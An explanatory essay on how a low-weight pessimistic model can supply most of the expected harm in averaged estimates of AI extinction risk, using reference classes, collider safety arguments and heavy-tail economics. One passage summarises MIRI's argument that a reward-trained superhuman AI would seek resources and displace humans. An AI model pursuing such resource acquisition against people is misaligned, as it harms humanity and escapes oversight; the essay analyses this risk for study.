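# How a small weight on catastrophe can dominate expected harm from AI

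## Rival reference classes and the prior that mixes them

Estimates of the chance that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity range from a small fraction of one percent to more than 90%. Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence or superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. No such system exists, so there is no record of how often one causes human extinction. Some estimators reason from how AI systems work. Others use the track record of something comparable, such as earlier inventions or the spread of humans among other animals, and these records lead to very different estimates. An estimator who cannot choose between the records can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely its record seems to be the right comparison. A record that the estimator considers probably irrelevant can still account for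 most of the expected harm in that average.

A *reference class* is a set of past or comparable cases used to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case, based on how often that outcome occurred in the set. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of car insurance. To estimate a new customer's chance of a crash, an insurer looks at drivers in the same city, then narrows the class after learning the customer's age and type of car. No class is clearly the correct one, but the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For superhuman AI, the choice between two classes that serious people have proposed changes the estimate by a factor of more than a thousand.

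### Two defaults

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect catastrophe unless something unusual prevents it. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, limits the claim in its title to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site). MIRI's statement *The Problem* calls extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not step in, and MIRI's research leadership puts the chance above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

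The argument behind that number is roughly as follows. A system that can finish long and difficult projects has to pursue its targets tenaciously and work around obstacles. Developers train such systems by rewarding behaviour, which gives them no reliable way to choose what the system ends up pursuing. Almost any target is easier to reach with more resources and fewer competitors, and humans use up resources and could build a competitor. The argument concludes that humans lose even if the AI bears them no malice. MIRI thinks it is enough for the AI to behave like "a new intelligent species that is indifferent to human life".

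Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025) compares AI to electricity, a technology with enormous effects that societies nonetheless absorb. "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact," they write. Drawing on past technological revolutions, they expect adoption to be slow and institutions to shape the result. They reject the tendency of both utopian and dystopian forecasts to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

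Both sides use the word "species", and much of their disagreement is about that comparison. If superhuman AI resembles a more capable species arriving in a habitat, the relevant precedents are mammoths and island birds, whereas if it resembles electricity, they are other inventions, none of which has ended humanity.

Neither pair got its view by looking up cases, though. MIRI lists overreliance on analogies among the common mistakes in thinking about AI, because a machine with human-like intelligence is something new. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that extinction from AI has any usable reference class, and they offer no low number to set against MIRI's high one. A third person, who finds both outlooks arguable and still wants a probability to start from, turns them into rival frequencies that neither camp proposed.

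### Averaging models when only one is right

A *prior* is the probability that someone starts from before taking in the evidence particular to the case. A *mixture prior* is a starting probability that averages several rival models or reference classes. Each of these is a *component*. Each component has a *weight*, which is the estimator's degree of belief that this component is the right one, and the weights sum to 1. If component 1 gives catastrophe the probability p₁ and has weight w₁, and so on for the others, then the probability of catastrophe after averaging is

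mixture mean = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

When the prior has two components, we can call the one that assigns catastrophe a high probability the *pessimistic component* and the one that assigns it a low probability the *benign component*.

The average is easy to misread. Suppose a workshop receives an unlabeled crate of bolts from one of two suppliers. Half of the first supplier's bolts fail under load, compared with one in a thousand of the second's. If the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the crate came from the first supplier, the chance that the next bolt fails is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 10%.

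But no supplier makes bolts that fail 10% of the time. The 10% reflects the buyer's uncertainty about which supplier made the bolts. If the workshop tests a hundred of them, most likely none will fail, and otherwise about fifty will. A buyer who budgets for ten broken bolts is planning for a result that almost certainly won't happen.

Someone who adopts a mixture prior believes that one of these models is right but doesn't know which. Someone who instead thinks AI is a bit like a new species and a bit like electricity, and that the risk is therefore middling, has a single model with a middling probability in it. The two people can assign the same probability to one irreversible event, but the person with the mixture expects good evidence to move that estimate a long way up or down, as finding the label would.

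Reference classes fit this scheme a little awkwardly. A crate comes from one supplier, whereas superhuman AI could be an invention and a newly arrived capable agent at the same time, so it can belong to both classes. For the mixture to make sense, "the species class is the right one" has to mean that the chance of extinction for humans matches the frequency in that class. The frequencies differ, so at most one class can be right in this sense. (All of them might be wrong, of course, and a careful estimator would keep some weight back for that.)

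*Expected harm* is the sum of each outcome's probability times the size of its loss. A 2% chance of losing £10,000 is an expected harm of £200. If extinction is the only loss considered and its size is L, expected harm is the mixture mean times L. With two components, this is w₁p₁L + w₂p₂L. Because each term multiplies a weight by a probability, a component with a small weight can still have a large term if its probability is high.

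### Freitas-Groff's collection of base rates

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to put numbers on the reference classes that people mention informally when they argue about superhuman AI. To his knowledge, nobody had tried this before. He did so because forecasters tend to do better when they start with how often something happens in comparable cases and then adjust, a claim he supports with work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Philip Tetlock and their co-authors.

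Freitas-Groff knew the standard complaint about "reference-class tennis", in which each side puts forward its favourite class and nothing gets settled. He answers that a collection of reference classes at least shows which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low probability. He also discusses an older essay in which Yudkowsky objected to people who invoke comparable cases to end a conversation, and he wants people to use such cases to begin one.

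For each class, he gathered several estimates of how often extinction, or a proxy for it, had occurred, and converted them into risks per event and over ten and fifty years. He started by weighting the estimates within a class equally, then gave less weight to those that largely repeated one another and sometimes adjusted the weights where he had a strong intuition. His fifty-year extinction figures follow.

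| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species displaced by a more capable one | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |
| Known human extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% |
| Defective products | nearly 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% |

Freitas-Groff calls his analysis "a rough, non-academic exercise" and admits that he was not always rigorous about the exact model. He considers the last two classes the least informative. The AI class extrapolates to eight billion deaths from a few dozen fatal incidents at most, and the product class requires someone to decide what kind of car recall is comparable to human extinction. The other three classes need closer examination because their means measure different things.

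**Displaced species.** Half of all megafauna species (mammoths and other very large animals) and two-thirds of the genera died out in the millennia after humans arrived. Humans may be unusual, since Freitas-Groff knew of no other ape or primate that had caused extinctions, so he also divided the 50% by eight, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species. The resulting estimate is 50%, 6.25% or 0.11%, depending on whether one expects superhuman AI to behave like humans, a typical great ape or a typical primate. He added projections of how many of today's mammals will disappear, and records of island birds, for which each introduced mammal predator raised a species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

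The fifty-year version needs a further assumption about speed, since humans took tens of thousands of years to drive the megafauna extinct. If AI moves at the pace of a biological species, the human-based estimates drop to zero for the first fifty years. If time is measured in computations instead of years, the whole historical toll falls within those fifty years. Freitas-Groff gave some weight to each assumption.

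The 6.69% is itself an average of very unequal entries. His figure for the eventual toll, with no time limit, is based on seventeen estimates with a weighted mean of 11%, and twelve of them are below that mean. The figures are also somewhat rough, as he warns. His summary gives a fifty-year mean of 6.69%, while the detailed section on species gives 8.24%. That difference is small compared with the gap between this class and the next.

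The class of **known extinction threats** treats superhuman AI as one more proposed cause of human extinction. Freitas-Groff took threats with partly empirical probability estimates: asteroids, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, nuclear war, and biological attacks extrapolated to eight billion deaths. The mean is 0.00539%, or about one in 18,600. He suspects that this is too low for AI, because a system with goals might seek out survivors, unlike an asteroid. One could also argue that it is too high, because these threats have withstood some scrutiny, while the case for the AI threat rests mostly on argument.

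**Threatening inventions.** Here the class contains no catastrophes whatever. No invention has caused human extinction, so the raw frequency is zero, and taking zero at face value would mean treating a short clean record as proof of impossibility. Freitas-Groff used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior instead, which statisticians call the Jeffreys prior. A Beta distribution spreads belief over all the values that an unknown frequency could have, from 0 to 1, and its two parameters work like imaginary observations. Beta(0.5, 0.5) amounts to starting with half a catastrophe and half a non-catastrophe already in the record. After n inventions, of which k caused extinction, the estimate is (k + 0.5) / (n + 1). With k = 0 this becomes

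1 / (2n + 2).

Before any inventions, the estimate is one half. After nine harmless ones, it falls to 1/20, or 5%, the figure Freitas-Groff reports when he counts broad categories of threatening invention. Counting individual inventions gives a larger n and lowers the estimate to 0.6%. His 3.94% is a weighted mean over several such ways of counting.

The number therefore depends heavily on the prior and on how short the list is. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), nine harmless categories would have given 1/11, or about 9%. Nine categories are too few to constrain the choice of prior much. Even if the true rate of extinction were 40% per category, all nine would turn out harmless about one time in a hundred. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the result as something like an upper bound, since it ignores everything else we know, including the fact that humans have been around for hundreds of thousands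 of years. The result is larger than an advocate of the normal-technology view might have expected from the history of technology, but 3.94% is not evidence that inventions are dangerous.

The fifty-year figure averages 3.75% across all the classes. Freitas-Groff concludes that reference classes give a non-speculative reason for concern about AI, but that most of them do not support a probability of doom above 50%. Only the megafauna class comes close to that. MIRI's figure of more than 90% has to come from the argument about goals and training, because the reference classes don't support a number that high.

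### An estimator who mostly doubts the species class

A person might think that humanity will probably survive superhuman AI, as it has survived other dangers, but be unable to dismiss the comparison with displaced species. She gives the species class a weight of 10% and a benign class 90%. For her pessimistic component, she uses the 6.69% from Freitas-Groff's collection.

For the benign component she could use the inventions class, which is the closest match to what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. However, its 3.94% is within a factor of two of the species figure of 6.69%, and it is that high mainly because the list of inventions is short. The known-threats class suits her outlook better, because she believes that things people fear will end humanity very rarely do. Its figure is 0.00539%, roughly 1,240 times smaller than the species figure. The loss L is human extinction in both components,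 so they differ only in how probable they make it. L excludes permanent loss of control with survivors, as does Freitas-Groff's definition of extinction.

Her weights are assumed rather than measured. Freitas-Groff, who compiled the numbers, gives the species class the most weight and known threats the second most, so 10% is low by his standards.

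## The case that the pessimistic component supplies most of the expected harm

The estimator has put 10% on the species class and 90% on the known-threats class. With the frequencies from Freitas-Groff, that is all she needs to work out how much of her expected harm comes from each. Let w be the weight on the pessimistic component, so that the benign component has weight 1 − w. Let p_H be the high probability of catastrophe in the pessimistic component and p_L the low one in the benign component. The mixture mean is then

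m = w·p_H + (1 − w)·p_L.

Her expected harm is m·L, where L is the loss from extinction, and the part that comes from the pessimistic component is w·p_H·L. Dividing the part by the whole gives the pessimistic share of expected harm:

share = w·p_H / (w·p_H + (1 − w)·p_L).

In her case the species term is 0.1 × 6.69%, or 0.669%, and the known-threats term is 0.9 × 0.00539%, or 0.00485%. The mean is about 0.67%, and about 99% of it comes from the species class, even though she thinks that class has only a 10% chance of being the right one.

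L cancels, so the pessimistic component's share of expected harm would be the same for a small loss as for extinction. The size of the loss affects how much anyone should care about a 0.67% chance of it, but not how much of that 0.67% comes from each component.

### How small a weight is enough

The pessimistic component supplies more than half of the expected harm when its term is larger than the other one, that is, when w·p_H > (1 − w)·p_L. Dividing both sides by (1 − w)·p_H gives

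w/(1 − w) > p_L/p_H.

The left side is the odds that the pessimistic component is correct, and the right side is the benign probability divided by the pessimistic one. *Tail dominance* occurs when a component satisfies this condition with a weight under one half. Because p_L is smaller than p_H by definition, some weights under one half always satisfy it, but if the two probabilities are similar, those weights are all close to one half.

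When the species class is compared with known threats, the fraction is about 1/1,240, so the threshold weight is about 0.08%. Even if the estimator were 99.9% sure that species such as the mammoth are irrelevant to AI, the species class would still supply 55% of her expected harm.

The mean also can't go below w·p_H, however safe the benign class turns out to be. Suppose she concludes from better data that the figure for the known threats is one in a billion rather than one in 18,600. Her mean drops only from 0.674% to 0.669%. To get a much lower number, she has to change her mind about the 10% or the 6.69%.

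### The same fraction as a posterior probability

Suppose the catastrophe happens, and an observer who shared the estimator's prior (and is somehow still around) wants to know which class was the right one. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Here the evidence is the catastrophe:

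P(pessimistic component right | catastrophe) = p_H·w / m.

When the losses are equal, the pessimistic component's share of expected harm equals the probability that the component is correct, given that catastrophe occurs.

The crate of bolts works the same way. If the next bolt fails, the chance that the crate came from the bad supplier rises from 20% to 0.1/0.1008, or about 99%, because the good supplier's bolts hardly ever fail. The estimator starts with odds of 1 to 9 on the species class, and extinction would multiply those odds by 1,240, to about 138 to 1.

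The 99% means only that if things do go wrong, it will probably be because AI was like a new species. People can easily misread it as confidence in the species class, but the estimator still thinks there is a 90% chance that the class is the wrong one, and she thinks humanity will almost certainly survive.

### Unequal losses

If the two components involve losses of different sizes, L_H and L_L, each term keeps its own loss, and the pessimistic component supplies more than half of the expected harm when

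w/(1 − w) > (p_L·L_L) / (p_H·L_H).

If the pessimistic loss is ten times the benign one, the pessimistic component can supply the same share of expected harm with a tenth of the odds it would need if the losses were equal. With unequal losses, that share measures only harm and no longer equals the probability that the pessimistic component was right.

Counting other losses can also raise the benign component's share. A technology can be normal and still kill a lot of people, as cars do, so the estimator might add deaths from ordinary AI accidents and misuse to her benign component. To match the species term, that component would need an expected loss of about 0.74% of humanity. With eight billion people alive, that is roughly 60 million deaths, a toll on the scale of the Second World War. And this counts extinction as only eight billion deaths. If she also counts the future generations who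 would never live, ordinary accidents have to be worse still to compete. (All of this assumes that the losses have known sizes.)

### A benign class that is less benign

All of these calculations used known threats as the benign class. If the estimator had instead used threatening inventions, whose figure is 3.94%, her mean would be about 4.2%, and the species class would supply only 16% of it. The threshold weight would rise from 0.08% to 37%.

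| Weight on the species class | Mean, against known threats | Species share | Mean, against inventions | Species share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 55% | 3.94% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.072% | 93% | 3.97% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.67% | 99% | 4.2% | 16% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 99.9% | 5.3% | 63% |

Switching to inventions makes her six times more worried overall, but the pessimistic component matters much less, so a high mean does not imply that the pessimistic component dominates.

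At her 10% weight, the species class supplies more than half of the expected harm whenever the benign figure is below 6.69%/9, or about 0.74%. The known-threats figure is 1/138 of that threshold. Freitas-Groff suspects that this figure is too low for AI, but even if it were a hundred times higher, the species class would still supply 58% of the expected harm.

The inventions figure is much more sensitive to how inventions are counted. Its formula, 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of harmless inventions, falls below 0.74% only once n reaches 67. Freitas-Groff estimates 5% from broad categories, well above that threshold, and 0.6% from individual inventions, just below it. So tail dominance can depend on whether, say, the fission bomb and the hydrogen bomb count as one threatening invention or two.

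Which class is the pessimistic one also depends on the time horizon. Over ten years instead of fifty, his mean for the species class is 1.64%, because even a fast-moving AI might need time to do what humans did to the megafauna. His ten-year mean for the inventions class is higher, at 3.63%, so an estimator who had picked inventions as her benign component would have the two labels reversed over that period.

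The algebra still holds, but averaging rival reference classes doesn't produce tail dominance by itself. The dominance comes from the estimator's belief that the chance of catastrophe in the benign class is very close to zero.

### How much to trust a tiny probability

Probabilities that close to zero seldom come from counting. Nobody has watched a billion particle colliders and seen one destroy the earth. Such figures usually come from an argument, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this for risks with low probabilities and very high stakes. Let X be the event that the catastrophe occurs and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

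P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | ¬A)·P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. A safety report gives P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning holds. The reader wants P(X).

The mixture mean applies here too, with "the argument is sound" as the benign component and "the argument is flawed" as the pessimistic one. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument looks very solid. A reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the reader's estimate. The total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure.

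By the share formula, 99.9% of the reader's risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A one-in-a-million doubt about the argument would have been enough for that possibility to supply half the risk. The "pessimistic" component in this example still makes survival 99.9% likely, because it only has to put the risk far above one in a billion. Ord and colleagues also give the Bayesian reading: if the catastrophe did occur, a mistake in the report would be a much likelier explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

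Is one in a thousand a fair guess for the chance of a flaw? Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if all of them got the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so they treat this as a lower bound on serious errors (while allowing that the hard sciences may do better). They sort the errors into three levels:

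- The background theory can be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew about radioactive heating.
- The model built on a good theory can leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.
- The calculation can contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

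### The collider case

Their main test case was particle physics. Some people feared that colliders might create a black hole that would swallow the earth, or "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential analysis for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis has about thirty steps. If each step has only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%, which is far larger than two in a billion.

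The safety case for that machine did have a flaw. It relied on the earth and other bodies having survived natural bombardment by cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find their own planet intact, however dangerous the universe is, so the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this effect, they still estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year.

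Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, would have to be for society to accept it. Destroying the earth in 2008 would have killed 6.5 billion people, not counting later generations. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, P(X | ¬A)·P(¬A) has to be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 0.00000015. If only one in ten thousand arguments of this quality has a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without an argument for it. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative and did not claim that the collider was dangerous, but they concluded that the existing safety report should not be the last word.

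The weak spot is P(X | ¬A), about which, as they concede, we have very little idea. One could reply that a mistake in a safety report doesn't create black holes. If the report had never existed, a physicist would still have had reasons to think that a new collider was unlikely to destroy the earth, and those reasons survive the mistake. How far below 0.15% they push the number is a question about physics, and the formula can't settle it. (The LHC has since run for more than a decade, but that tells us almost nothing. Someone who put the risk at one in a million and someone who put it at one in a billion both expected the earth to survive.)

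### Does the uncertainty cut both ways?

Ord and colleagues agree that a possible flaw in the argument for an arbitrary estimate only makes the estimate more uncertain, and that the truth might just as well be lower. But when the estimate is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, and practically any value for P(X | ¬A) will be higher. The correction hardly matters for larger estimates. The same doubt that takes an estimate from 0.001% to 0.002% would take another from 10% to 10.001%. The two benign classes differ in the same way. The species term adds about 0.67 percentage points to either, which is much more than the original figure for the known threats but only a small addition to the figure for the inventions.

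Another objection is that the situation is hopeless, because any further argument could be flawed too. They answer that the doubt can shrink a long way without reaching zero. If two arguments for safety are independent, catastrophe requires both to fail, which is less likely than either failing alone. They praise a 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for combining arguments in this way. Giddings and Mangano argue that any black holes would evaporate. Black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and those made in a collider could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays are harmless only if they lost it. If they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would also have produced them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, and any kind that could eat the earth quickly would have destroyed those stars, which we can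 see are still there. The remaining kinds would eat the earth too slowly to matter. Similarly, a second independent reason to doubt the species class would lower the estimator's mean, whereas a more precise asteroid count would not.

They also consider the worry that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Their reply is that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two expected losses cancel out. A pessimistic component therefore matters to a decision only if it makes the catastrophe likelier under one choice than under another. Unlike the pencil example, the species class comes with a mechanism of sorts, which is competition for resources with a more capable rival.

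Finally, the paper applies the method to its own argument. If there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate is 0.9 × the report's one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. Even for a reader this sceptical of tail dominance, the estimate is a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the 10% chance that the argument is right.

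### Safety claims for AI systems

Developers have begun to face this problem with AI. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a claim about how safe a system is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes one for a coding agent, which its authors wrote as a trial of their method. Its top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. (The case is meant to inform a decision about funding further work, and it does not argue that the agent is ready to deploy.)

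Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish confidence in an argument like that from the probability in the claim itself. In their analogy, a listener should be 95% confident in a forecast of sun if the forecaster has been wrong on one such forecast in twenty. They then examine a seven-component fragment of a safety case, which argues that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in every component, and they doubt that anyone could reach that level where the components depend on judgments about the future. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Several separate arguments for the same claim might do better, as with the black holes.

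As a rough illustration, suppose that we have 95% confidence in the argument, that the risk is at the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000 if the argument holds, and that the chance of unacceptable harm is 1% if it fails. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,700, and 84% of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument fails. The 1% figure is invented, and it is again the number that nobody knows.

### Three models instead of two

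Many people who are unsure about AI are torn between more than two views of it. The blogger titotal gives an example in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, a post about what it means to be uncertain of a probability. (P(doom) usually means the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) In the example, a woman named Harriet can't decide between three models, which titotal says are deliberately simplified.

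| Model | Weight | Chance of doom | Contribution to the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence scales without limit and AI improves explosively | 5% | almost 100% | 5 points |
| AI becomes powerful slowly, with warning shots along the way | 70% | 1% | 0.7 points |
| The current boom is hype and true AGI is a century away | 25% | one in a trillion | practically nothing |

Harriet's mean probability of doom is 5.7%, and about 88% of that comes from the first model. She gives 95% of her weight to the other two models, but her mean is nearly six times the higher of their estimates, which is 1%. The threshold formula still works with more than two components if we combine all but the first into one. Her second and third models have an average doom probability of 0.74%, so the first would supply most of the total even if she cut its weight from 5% to 0.8%.

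titotal recommends that Harriet keep all three models in mind instead of remembering only the 5.7%. If she reads about a hole in the security around biological weapons, that should raise the risk in the second model and hardly touch the other two. Suppose it triples the second model's figure, to 3%. Her mean goes up by 1.4 points. If she instead moves five points of weight from the second model to the first, the mean goes up by almost 5 points. Most of what could change her overall number is evidence about which model is right.

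A commenter on the post identifies the calculation as the law of total probability: the chance of doom is the sum, over the scenarios, of the chance of each scenario times the chance of doom within it. On this view Harriet has no freedom here. If she means her weights and her conditional probabilities, 5.7% is her probability, and reporting 1% because that is what her favourite model gives would contradict the other things she believes. titotal accepts the arithmetic and remains suspicious of what people do with single numbers like this one. (Other ways of combining the estimates would give her a lower figure.)

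Harriet is made up, but real experts also seem to fall into groups with very different estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) draws on work by Field, who found two polarised camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low P(doom), and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. Someone who can't tell which camp is right can treat the two views as components of a mixture. Polarisation alone isn't enough for tail dominance, though. If the tool camp's figure were 2% and the agent camp's 50%, the agent camp would need a weight of about 4% to supply most of the expected harm. If the tool camp's figure were one in a million, almost any weight would be enough.

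### The mirror case

Ord and colleagues note that the situation is symmetric for extremely high estimates, where doubt about the argument lowers the probability. Suppose that someone persuaded by MIRI gives 95% to a model in which doom is 99.9% certain, and the remaining 5% to a benign model in which survival is practically assured. The chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.1% plus 0.05 × 100%, or about 5.1%. The benign model, which this person thinks is almost certainly wrong, supplies 98% of it. In general, the benign component's share of the chance of survival is

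(1 − w)(1 − p_L) / (1 − m),

and it exceeds one half when (1 − w)/w is greater than (1 − p_H)/(1 − p_L).

This result also depends on a probability being close to an extreme, in this case certainty of doom. If the pessimistic model gave doom a probability of only 90%, the bottom of the range that MIRI's leadership gives, it would already include a 10% chance of survival, and a benign component with a 5% weight would supply only about a third of the total probability of survival.

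Yudkowsky has described his own hopes in much this way. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an exchange with anonymous questioners, he calls the situation incredibly grim and sees no way out through hard work alone. He says people can hope for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model". Survival is very unlikely under his model, so most of the chance of survival has to come from the model being wrong somewhere.

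The same thing can happen to an estimate based on a list of ways humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) estimates P(doom) from such a list, which includes a cultural change that halts AI development. It multiplies the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. The product is the probability of doom only if the list is complete. Suppose that a long list leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and that there is a 5% chance that it omits a story which would save humanity half the time. The chance of survival rises to about 2.6%, nearly all of it from the possible omitted story.

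## Losses without a known upper limit

In every calculation so far, the catastrophe had a known size and the estimator was unsure only about its probability. But AI could cause losses of any size from one death to extinction, and she may not know how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Her rival models can then differ in their *tails*, the probabilities they assign to extreme losses.

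A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme losses become rarer so slowly that they can govern the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum loss of 1 and an index a, the chance that the loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = 1/x^a.

A Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of 1 and tail index a has a mean of a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and an infinite mean otherwise. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of a loss greater than x is e^(−x), which falls by a factor of about 22,000 each time x increases by ten.

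Suppose the estimator gives 1% weight to a Pareto loss with index 1.5 and 99% to an exponential loss with mean 1. The Pareto component then accounts for all but about one in 55,000 of the losses above 20. Lowering its weight from 1% to 0.01% would make extreme losses a hundred times rarer, but their probability would still fall with size at the Pareto rate, because the exponential term is negligible for large enough losses. A mixture of a few components always has a tail as heavy as the heaviest tail among its components.

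A model can account for practically all of the worst losses and still add little to the average. The Pareto component has a mean of 3 and a weight of 1%, so it contributes 0.03 to the mixture mean of 1.02, or about 3%. Losses above 20 occur about once in 9,000 draws and contribute less than 1% of expected harm.

If the index is 1.01, the Pareto mean rises to 101 and the component contributes about half of the mixture mean. But half of that 101 comes from losses larger than 10^30, which no record of real losses could ever confirm. At an index of 1 or below, the Pareto mean is infinite, and any positive weight on it, even one in a trillion, makes the mixture mean infinite too.

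### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An average of several models can also have an infinite expectation even when each model's expectation is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption, after subtracting climate damage, is C. He asks how much consumption people would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. They would give up a lot if the future might be very poor, because an extra unit is worth more to someone who has little. His utility function values an extra unit at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. The amount they would give up is the expectation of e^(−ηY) multiplied by a discount factor, where Y is the logarithm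 of C.

Suppose that Y has a normal distribution and that people know its mean μ and its standard deviation s. The expectation is then finite:

e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

But nobody knows s, which stands for something like how strongly the climate amplifies a shock. Weitzman gives people a prior over s proportional to 1/s^k and lets them learn from n observations. To predict Y, they average over the values of s that remain possible:

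f(y) = ∫ h(y | s) p(s | data) ds.

Here h(y | s) is the normal distribution with scale s, and p(s | data) is the posterior density of that scale. This is a mixture with a component for every possible s, so it uses an integral instead of a sum.

Each component has a thin tail, but the mixture is a Student-t distribution, whose density far from the centre falls only in proportion to 1/|y|^(n + k). More observations (a larger n) raise the exponent and thin the tail, but the tail still follows a power law for any finite n. Most observations come from the middle of a distribution, so even a long record leaves the frequency of extremes uncertain.

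The expectation diverges because the weight on a component with large s falls like 1/s^(n + k), while the expectation within that component grows like e^(η²s²/2). The table shows only these two factors, the ones that matter for large s, with η = 2 and n + k = 10.

| Scale s | Relative weight | Expectation in the component | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,024 | 2,981 | 2.9 |
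| 3 | 1 in 59,049 | 66 million | 1,112 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 79 trillion | 75 million |

Every entry is finite, but the products grow without limit. Weitzman's proof doesn't require a normal distribution. It also covers distributions that cap losses for any given s, because a larger s raises the cap.

The infinity depends on the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman was willing to drop this assumption. He set a floor on consumption and linked it to a parameter λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own end. If λ is 100, people would give up about 1% of their consumption to avoid a 0.01% risk. With η = 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when λ is 100 and about 0.1% when λ is 1,000.

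With a floor in place, the expectation is finite, but by the theorem it grows without bound as λ does, whatever n and k are. For a given λ, more data bring the expectation closer to its true value, but a large enough λ can always undo the improvement. Tail dominance therefore occurs with a continuous range of models as well as with two. If the floor is low enough, the components with very large s supply nearly all of the expectation, however small their weight given the data.

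### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used earthquakes to explain what the theorem would mean in practice. A planner who ignores any earthquake rarer than once in a century might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. Normally, taking rarer earthquakes into account changes that distance a little and then it settles. If the theorem applied, it would go to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settle. (Nordhaus calls this "strong tail dominance", which is a different thing from a low-weight component supplying most of the harm.)

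He argued that a heavy tail isn't enough to make the expected loss infinite. In his simplified version, 1/C has a Pareto distribution with index a, where C is consumption. As c approaches zero, the chance that consumption falls below c shrinks like c^a, while the loss of utility grows like 1/c^(η − 1). The expected loss is infinite only if η is greater than 1 + a.

He estimated how heavy the tail of real economic disasters is from ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail index was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even with the lower figure, η would have to be above 3.4 for the theorem to hold, whereas Weitzman considers 2 plausible. This is some evidence against the theorem's conditions, but it comes from countries that collapsed while most of the world did not, and the most extreme observations are all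 from Liberia.

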